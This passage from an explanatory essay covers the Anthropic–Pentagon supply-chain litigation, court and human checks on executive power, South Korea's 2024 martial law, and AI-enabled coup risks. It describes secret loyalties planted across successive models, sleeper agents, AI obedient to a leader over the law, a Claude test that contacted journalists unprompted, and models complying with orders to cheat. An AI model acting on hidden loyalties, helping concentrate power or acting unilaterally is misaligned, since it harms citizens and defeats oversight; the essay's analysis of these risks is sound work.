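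Many new uses of AI fall into that zone because Congress has not considered them. This tends to help the president, since courts sometimes treat long silence as consent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's agreement to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had tolerated similar agreements for years. A president can also claim the strongest position by citing an old emergency statute that seems broad enough to cover the action.

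Laws that predate AI can also limit its use. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their right to free speech. Its exceptions include authorised law enforcement, so government lawyers would probably justify a list of critics by calling them suspects.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

The first large court test of the executive's power over AI, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), was about a contract. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The parties agreed that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

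In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. Several agencies began cutting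 off Claude that same day, before the Pentagon had completed any formal paperwork.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. Challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions after 17 days, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like sabotage. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

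Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In the Pentagon memo that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet two days after signing the memo, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

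Lin accepted that courts should defer to the executive on national security and that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

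The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, which requires no bad motive. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing government work more than once. There had also been a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January raid that captured Maduro. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic's training would shape each one.

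The appeals court majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to retaliate for its views. It also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. It concluded that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

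Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress had been concerned about deliberate, deceptive attacks. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

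### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the two laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The definition also affected how much evidence the government needed. Lin required some reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and found none. The majority considered the restrictions themselves to be the risk, and Anthropic had openly admitted to them.

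The courts disagreed about free speech. Looking at much the same events, Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the majority saw a failed negotiation. Deference to the government may explain part of the difference. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic, points out that the majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments. According to Law&Crime, the government had argued that deference was "at its apex" in such a case.

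Predicting outcomes from the text of a law is therefore risky. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) described the designation as political theatre that would not last, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, but half of it is still in effect.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. He noted that the court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In December 2025 the full court also threw out a panel's opinion in a dispute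 over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and kept an injunction against the agency largely in force (Orrick, *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction*, 2025).

The designation remains in place. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, during the war with Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges considered the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company less important than judicial interference in how the military obtained AI in wartime. The Justice Department had argued that the court had no power to suspend the designation, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. Anthropic waited 200 days for a ruling, even though the case was expedited.

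### Can a supplier act as a check?

Anthropic was in a far better position to sue than the journalist would be. The government had publicly named the company and cancelled its contracts, so Anthropic could easily show standing, and it could afford excellent lawyers. But the case was about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court decided whether the Pentagon could lawfully use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

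Anthropic would also have struggled to detect a breach of its two contract limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' messages in bulk, the company might not have known until the press reported it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits either.

Refusals built into a model avoid this problem because they work even if the company never hears of the request. But the D.C. Circuit majority treated such refusals as manipulation. A company that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders could also still face a dispute over what is lawful, and the Pentagon would expect its own lawyers to settle it.

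Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The supply-chain label makes those vendors more likely to accept the Pentagon's demand, since it shows them the penalties a refusal can bring. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Still, its refusal made the demand public, which helped legislators and voters learn of it.

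The government argues against supplier limits on the grounds that voters choose the president but did not elect Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a system on which operations depend. Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

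This argument deserves weight even from people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another company's limits might be worse. In 2022 one businessman, Elon Musk, affected a Ukrainian military operation when he declined to extend his Starlink satellite service for an attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea.

However, the argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to punish them. Anthropic had acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to a competitor. Congress is also elected, and it could write both limits into law. The Pentagon would then have to obey them whichever company supplied the model.

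### The Supreme Court and presidential power

The Supreme Court has recently enforced some limits on emergency and military powers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled six to three in February 2026 that a 1977 emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The ruling makes it harder for a president to base a sweeping AI order on vague language in an old statute. But the government had already collected more than $100 billion from the tariffs, and on the day of the ruling Trump announced a new global tariff under a different law.

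The Court also refused in December 2025 to let Trump deploy the National Guard in and around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. The statute lets a president call up the Guard when "the regular forces" cannot execute the laws. The majority thought that phrase probably meant the professional military, which Trump could use for law enforcement only in limited circumstances. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that the justices will examine a president's claim to need troops at home. The same reasoning could apply to military AI used for policing.

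The Court has been much more willing to let the president control other officials. The unitary executive theory rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Since 1935 the Court had let Congress protect members of some independent commissions from dismissal without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it sided with Trump over his removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Court has protected Lisa Cook, one of its governors, "for now", according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

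These decisions weaken bodies that might otherwise investigate the government's use of AI. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance. That left it with one member and no quorum.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could also make the unitary executive work in practice. A president may have the legal right to direct millions of employees, but cannot supervise all their decisions. Agencies could instead use AI systems that apply the president's preferences to each case. If a court upheld the president's right to direct those employees, it would be hard to object to the software merely because it made that control more effective.

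In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court also made it harder to punish a president afterwards. It ruled six to three that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Absolute immunity covers discussions with the Justice Department about whom to investigate, so a president who told prosecutors to work through the ranking model's list would probably be immune. Courts could still block the policy, and the officials who carried it out would not be immune, but the president could pardon them for federal crimes.

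### Does the executive obey?

Since 2025 the Trump administration has usually complied with prominent Supreme Court rulings against it. It stopped collecting the emergency tariffs, and Trump announced the National Guard's withdrawal from Chicago eight days after the Court ruled against him. Its record in the lower courts is worse. In July 2025 The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration. In 57 of them, about a third, it faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. These were accusations rather than findings, and some involved delay or incomplete answers.

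The clearest findings of noncompliance with court orders concern immigration. In January 2026, Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases, nearly all of them that month. Overloaded staff may explain some of the violations, but people stayed in detention after judges had ordered their release.

Officials can also obey an order narrowly and look for another way to do the same thing. When a judge blocked the use of Oregon's National Guard in Portland in October 2025, the administration sent members of California's Guard the next day, and the judge had to issue a second, broader order. If a court barred an agency from using one AI model, the agency could try to do the same work with another model or through a contractor. Outsiders would find that much harder to spot than soldiers arriving in a city.

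Courts are slow to punish officials who disobey their orders. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back flights taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. The planes did not return, and he began a contempt inquiry. An appeals panel threw out his initial finding, and in November the D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to reconsider that decision. Boasberg resumed the inquiry, and the administration went back to the appeals court. On 22 June 2026, fifteen months after the flights, judges were still deciding whether the inquiry could go ahead, and a majority of the full D.C. Circuit voted to rehear the dispute (*In re Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

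### Courts in Britain, France and Germany

European courts have already ruled on the domestic use of surveillance technology, and plaintiffs sometimes find it easier to get a hearing there. In Germany people can challenge a surveillance law directly if it is reasonably likely to affect them. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against two state laws that let police analyse large pools of data automatically, and it required a much clearer threshold for using such tools. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a police version of the ranking model.

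British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, but they can stop ministers and police from exceeding their powers. In 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously cancelled Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament, and MPs returned the next day. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found a Welsh police force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist. A special tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence services and can examine secret evidence, but complainants may never see it.

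In May 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the Paris police to stop using drones to enforce the pandemic lockdown. The police kept flying them over demonstrations, and the court issued a second order in December. Parliament passed a law in January 2022 that allowed police drones under certain conditions.

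## Officials and soldiers who refuse orders, and AI that replaces them

The Paris police could keep flying their drones after the first ruling because judges have no officers of their own to stop them. Presidents and prime ministers do command officers, but they depend on those officers to carry out their orders. One person can't read a million messages, block a parliament's gates and arrest its members, so a leader who wants to break the law needs many people to help and others to keep quiet about it.

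### Refusing, resigning, stalling and leaking

On 20 October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. Nixon then turned to the third in line, Robert Bork, who dismissed Cox that evening. But the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. The new prosecutor won the court case over the White House tapes, and that ruling ended Nixon's presidency.

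Stalling is less risky for officials than resigning. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, says career officials can misread guidance, stall or not know what the president wants. He quotes Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

Leaks help other checks to work. In June 2013, a few months after the *Clapper* plaintiffs lost for lack of proof, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret order that made a phone company hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could now prove that the programme affected it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful.

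Officials have selfish as well as moral reasons to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law protects federal employees from punishment at work if they refuse such orders, and that a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they obey.

Soldiers also have to guess what other soldiers will do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most will side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters seize radio stations to announce that they have won, since soldiers who believe this may side with them and make it true. A tenth of an army can prevail this way if the rest stay in barracks. By the same logic, a few early and visible refusals can stop a plot that most soldiers would have gone along with.

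### South Korea's six hours of martial law

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, sent troops to shut down the opposition-led National Assembly, which was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Special forces units received orders to prepare for a mission. Their superiors said the situation with North Korea was serious. |
| 22:17 | Yoon briefed ministers for about five minutes. |
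| 22:27 | He declared martial law on television. |
| 22:30 | The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told commanders by video link that he would punish disobedience. |
| 22:48 | Helicopter crews asked to fly troops through restricted airspace over Seoul. The capital's defence command refused because it did not know the purpose. |
| 22:53 | Yoon phoned the deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, for help in arresting opponents. Hong did not comply. |
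| About 23:00 | Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and lawmakers began climbing the fences. |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. |
| 23:31 | The helicopters got clearance. |
| 23:50 | The first ones reached the Assembly. |
| 00:36 | Soldiers broke windows and entered. Staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opened its session. At about this time Yoon ordered two commanders to drag the lawmakers out. |
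| 01:02 | All 190 members present voted to end martial law. |
| 01:11 | Troops began to withdraw. |
| 04:26 | Yoon announced that he would lift martial law. |

South Korea's legislature had an unusually strong legal power and used it quickly. Under the constitution, a majority of all members, 151 of 300, can end martial law, and the president has no veto. The 172 opposition members who got in were enough, though 18 from Yoon's own party joined them. The US Congress has no such power over emergencies. When it voted to end the one Trump had declared to fund the border wall, he vetoed the resolution.

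But the lawmakers first had to reach the chamber and stay there. In its April 2025 ruling removing Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court held that the quick vote was "only possible due to public resistance" and the passive way soldiers and police did their jobs (English text in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025).

A routine approval requirement may have caused the most valuable delay. The helicopters waited 43 minutes for clearance and arrived about 20 minutes after getting it. If they had got it immediately, the first troops could have landed shortly after 23:00, when lawmakers were only starting to climb the fences. The officers who refused clearance were following a rule about unexplained flights and may not have been trying to defend democracy.

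Other soldiers were slow on purpose. Some heading for an election commission building pulled over at rest stops, and others ate noodles at a convenience store. At the Assembly, troops hesitated in front of unarmed citizens. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the young paratroopers had grown up with films and novels about South Korea's earlier military rule. Soldiers in a country without that memory might hesitate less.

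The vote and the soldiers' reluctance probably depended on each other. Legislators might not have reached a quorum if the troops had moved faster. Soldiers who disliked their orders, in turn, would have had no point at which they could lawfully stop if the vote had not taken place. The troops began leaving nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon gave in.

Many people did obey, and about 1,500 soldiers deployed that night. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he ignored a request to track politicians because it was illegal without a warrant. But he also sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court later removed him for trying to keep lawmakers out, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Reading the official-looking martial law decree was enough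 for the police to seal the gates to everyone, including lawmakers.

The part of the plan that needed the fewest people went more smoothly. About ten soldiers entered the election commission's headquarters, where no crowd had gathered and no vote could send them home. They took the phones of the staff on duty and photographed the computer systems.

### What happened to those who obeyed

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for rebellion. The judge found that he had tried to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time (Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026)). Kim, the defence minister, got 30 years and Cho got 12. Just Security reports that the court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not proved that the two knew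 and shared the plot's purpose.

The Seoul High Court is due to rule on former President Yoon's appeal on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced him on 4 December 2026 to 23 years in prison for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

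The courts sentenced officers well down the chain of command. Five senior commanders received between nine and 18 years in prison in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). A month earlier, a colonel who led special forces at the Assembly received 12 years and a brigadier general ten (윤, *법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*, 2026).

Commanders have an obvious reason to say afterwards that they refused orders, and the September verdict also casts doubt on one of the better-known accounts of refusal that night. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, told lawmakers that he had defied the order to drag them out and had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers. The judges found that he had played the leading part in trying to stop the vote, though they reduced his sentence for cooperating with investigators. They gave another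 commander some credit for sending his men unarmed, but attributed the lack of violence to passive field officers and soldiers and to the citizens who resisted (최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*).

The next South Korean officer who receives such an order will know about these prison sentences, which gives him a reason to refuse. Having such a reason is the third test of a check. An AI system does not have this reason, because it has no career to lose and cannot go to prison.

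### How AI could make supporters unnecessary

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that even dictators have always needed other people, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that need.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers and officials, but developers can train loyalty into a model. The paper does not predict slavish obedience by default, since there would be pressure to make government AI follow the law. Its concern is that a leader's real authority provides a respectable argument for building systems that obey. In one scenario, officials rush to deploy military robots during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

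An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve one employer while working for another. A chief executive who had replaced a company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model could then build the same loyalty into its successor until one was used in a ministry or an army, where nobody would have received an order they could refuse. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until something triggers them. Forethought says that in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very hard. It worries that auditors may later have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

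The third risk is that a few people get exclusive use of the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Governments and companies will have good security reasons to restrict such systems, but a president or chief executive may be able to demand access anyway. Leaders who take over a democracy from within usually spend years manoeuvring against courts, legislatures and rivals. An AI adviser far better than anyone else's would help them do this, and might also advise them on which AI systems would stay loyal in a crisis.

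Davidson adds in the interview that a coup could succeed if only a tenth of the military's AI obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a confusing constitutional crisis. Singh's logic applies here too, with AI systems that default to inaction taking the place of soldiers who stay in barracks.

The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at the tasks needed to seize power, and on governments putting it in charge of work that people now do. It also depends on the systems putting the leader's orders above the law, though developers and buyers can choose otherwise.

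### The president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein thinks much less capable AI could weaken officials' resistance. An agency could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo against what the president would probably want. He estimates that even the most studious presidents can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could supply a presidential opinion on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff could correct it by asking the president about a small sample of its decisions.

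Officials could then no longer stall by claiming not to know what the president wants, and colleagues could immediately see whose memos kept failing the check. This would be partly good for democracy, because voters elect presidents to carry out policies and officials can stall lawful ones too. But the model would apply the president's unlawful preferences in the same way.

AI could also let governments enforce their rules more fully than their staff can. Governments have far more rules than they can enforce, so officials overlook most minor violations. Rozenshtein imagines a system at the Department of Homeland Security that identifies every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and opens a case against each one. Congress set many penalties high because it assumed officials would save them for serious cases, so full enforcement would be harsher than Congress intended. A president could still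 argue that the constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed permits full enforcement, or even requires it.

A leader who wanted to hurt opponents would do better to detect everyone's violations and prosecute only some, because voters would probably object to a government that punished everyone for everything. Selective prosecution is also closer to the danger that Forethought describes. The ranking model could find a late form or an undeclared payment for a large share of the government's critics. Each case might be sound on its own, and a court would see the pattern only if someone could show who had committed similar violations without being prosecuted.

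The US government is not publicly known to have done much of this so far. O'Keefe and colleagues write that AI has not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, perhaps because of technical limits or inertia. In the closest precedent, in early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later asked staff to list their week's accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein says the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent, though he does not say that it did. Meta could not have refused to supply Llama, because anyone can download and run it.

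### How much resistance would be lost?

People obey bad orders more often than the argument may suggest. In Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because a man in a lab coat told them to. If most officials would obey bad orders, replacing them with obedient AI would remove less of a check on the executive.

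One refusal can spread, and one leak can expose a whole programme. In a later version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only four of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. The number of people involved matters even more for leaks than for refusals. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of exposing an unlawful programme, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 percent with 2,000 people and about 2 percent with 20.

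Automation will also be partial for a long time, and a leader will still need people to do the remaining work. AI can draw up a list of critics long before it can arrest them, so police officers and jailers could still refuse to detain them. But a government can audit someone, cancel a visa, stop a benefit or freeze a bank account without an arrest and almost entirely through software, so these are likely to be the first tasks that no official is in a position to refuse. A leader may also need only a few people for the remaining work and can choose them, as with the ten soldiers at the election commission.

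AI systems leave records, but these help only if someone outside the executive can read them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI to be designed to keep secrets, and suspect that officials may therefore come to prefer it for their most controversial work. But in tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators or journalists about apparent fraud after a prompt told it to act boldly. Few governments would buy a system that did this on its own initiative, and such a system could easily be wrong about what it had seen. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest instead that designers might build in automatic reports to Congress.

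### AI that refuses

Law-following AI would refuse instructions to break the law, whoever gives them. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued for it in a 2025 law review article, contrasting it with "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for the person they serve and try to avoid getting caught. They argued that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and that this matters most for agents doing the government's work. Forethought's first rule for AI systems is that they should obey the law. It adds that they should refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert secret loyalties into AI systems, because some steps towards a coup may be legal.

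Nixon needed only one of three officials to agree to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. If every copy of a model refuses an order, a leader cannot get around the refusal by asking another copy. But the copies also share weaknesses, so a wording that persuades one will probably persuade them all, which makes a thousand copies closer to one check than to a thousand.

Some developers already have rules about what their models should refuse to do. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares the model to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation power grabs have historically needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The prohibition is absolute only for attempts at extreme and illegitimate control over society. In lesser cases, Claude has to judge whether the process is fair, open and accountable.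 Ranking a president's critics for tax audits would probably be a lesser case. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-release models but not some specialised ones. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

Models may not follow such rules. In a study published in *Nature* in September 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate the reporting of die rolls to humans or language models, and higher reported numbers earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused, while the models usually complied. Warnings in the prompt reduced the cheating but seldom ended it. The models tested are now old, and cheating at dice is very different from helping with a coup, but the study does compare how people and machines respond to the same dishonest order.

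A real power grab would be harder to recognise. Forethought notes that many of the steps look like ordinary lobbying, legal research or security testing, and that the pattern might show only across many sessions. It therefore wants developers to log and review how people use their models, as well as train the models to refuse, though many government contracts rule out such monitoring.

### Who interprets the law, and who can retrain the model

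An AI model meant to follow the law needs a way to determine what the law is, sometimes before any court has ruled. A model that defers to the executive's own lawyers adds little to existing legal review, but if it relies on its own reading, a private company decides, through training, what an elected government may do.

Yoon's declaration shows how hard this could be. South Korean presidents can declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that he had misused that power. A cautious model might have obeyed that night, as the police did. But the constitution gives the president no power to suspend the Assembly, so an order to keep its members from meeting was unlawful even if the emergency was real. Narrow rules, such as never obstructing a legislature, a court or an election, would be easier to train and test than a general duty to obey the law, but they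 would miss slower abuses, including the ranking model.

A government may also be able to stop an AI model from refusing orders. It can fine-tune a model whose weights it holds, or choose one it can download. The Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic suggest that contract terms are easier to remove than Forethought hoped less than a year earlier, in April 2025. Forethought's reasoning was that governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. A statute requiring government AI to follow the law would be a stronger safeguard, but a president could veto it, and independent testers would have to check the systems actually in use.

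Finally, refusals could endanger legitimate defence. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be confident that an enemy would not exploit legal limits built into military AI. An enemy might feed a system false evidence that a lawful target was a hospital. One answer is to apply the strictest refusals to uses against a country's own citizens and institutions, and to have the system stop and ask a second authority when it is unsure. Asking still takes time. The 43 minutes that Seoul's air controllers spent asking about the helicopters may have saved the Assembly, but the same delay could have led to deaths if North Korea really had been attacking.

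## How military authority over AI could bypass the checks

Armed forces organise themselves to avoid delays like the one over Seoul, because soldiers under attack cannot wait for permission. Military-style authority means control through a single chain of command, with a duty to obey, secrecy, and little need for outside approval of each action. A government can place AI under this kind of authority by giving a system to the military or by running a civilian agency's AI the same way.

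In the United States, this authority starts with the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. Congress raises the forces, pays for them, writes their rules and declares war, but it cannot appoint a different commander. Orders run from the president to the defense secretary and then to the commander for a region or function. Under the principle that officers call unity of command, everyone on a mission answers to one person, so a colleague in another office cannot hold up an order.

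Soldiers must obey lawful orders or face punishment. American military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a soldier who refuses risks punishment if the order turns out to be lawful. Germany gives soldiers more freedom to refuse. In 2005 its Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq.

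Classification hides a programme from anyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know. Standing permission lets forces act without asking each time. For example, a ship's crew can shoot down an incoming missile under rules that a commander approved months earlier. This is sensible for missiles, but it weakens any check that works by examining individual decisions, because few are left to examine.

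### Who holds the bomb, and who can order its use

After the Second World War, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The War Department backed a bill that gave officers a large role. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. According to Forethought, the federation supported Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill for civilian control. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the weapons and factories in January 1947.

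Congress gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs by default, so the armed forces could not use them on their own. But the Act also let the president order the commission to hand bombs over "for such use as he deems necessary", according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Congress did not require anyone else to approve that order.

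The Act did not say who could order an attack. In an extract published by CrimeReads, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds it somewhat stunning that the United States still had no official policy on starting an atomic war almost three years after Hiroshima. Truman had settled the matter in practice by ordering, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, that no more bombs be used. In November 1950 he seemed to suggest that the field commander in Korea would control the bomb. After an outcry, the White House announced that only the president could authorise its use. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this remained a practice rather than a law.

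Civilian custody of nuclear weapons did not last. Truman sent nine bombs to the Air Force in the Pacific in 1951, and Eisenhower moved much of the stockpile into military hands. In the late 1950s Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the Kings Weapons* (2025) traces how sole presidential authority developed through trial and error.

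According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress or military advisers, and those advisers must pass on and carry out the order. The Service attributes this power to the president's constitutional role. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) adds that it also reflects statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act.

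The military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people wherever someone could tamper with or launch a nuclear weapon. This stops a rogue officer from acting alone, but it does not restrain the president. Codes confirm that a launch order comes from the president, but nobody has to agree that the order is justified. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

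Giving one elected civilian sole authority over nuclear weapons was also a check on the generals. According to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, Wellerstein argues that Truman's insistence on control helped prevent nuclear use and establish a norm against it. This arrangement is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for AI. A president may have only minutes to use a nuclear weapon, and nobody could use one unnoticed. An AI system could act just as fast, but the public might never find out what it had done.

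### Routes around the checks

A government can exempt a civilian AI system from the civilian AI rules described earlier by changing its legal category. Those rules do not apply to "national security systems", which under federal law include systems whose function involves intelligence or the command of forces. The category depends on how a system is used, so the same software can be subject to the rules in one use and exempt in another. Claude, a general-purpose assistant, reportedly helped with targeting in the war with Iran, according to Forethought.

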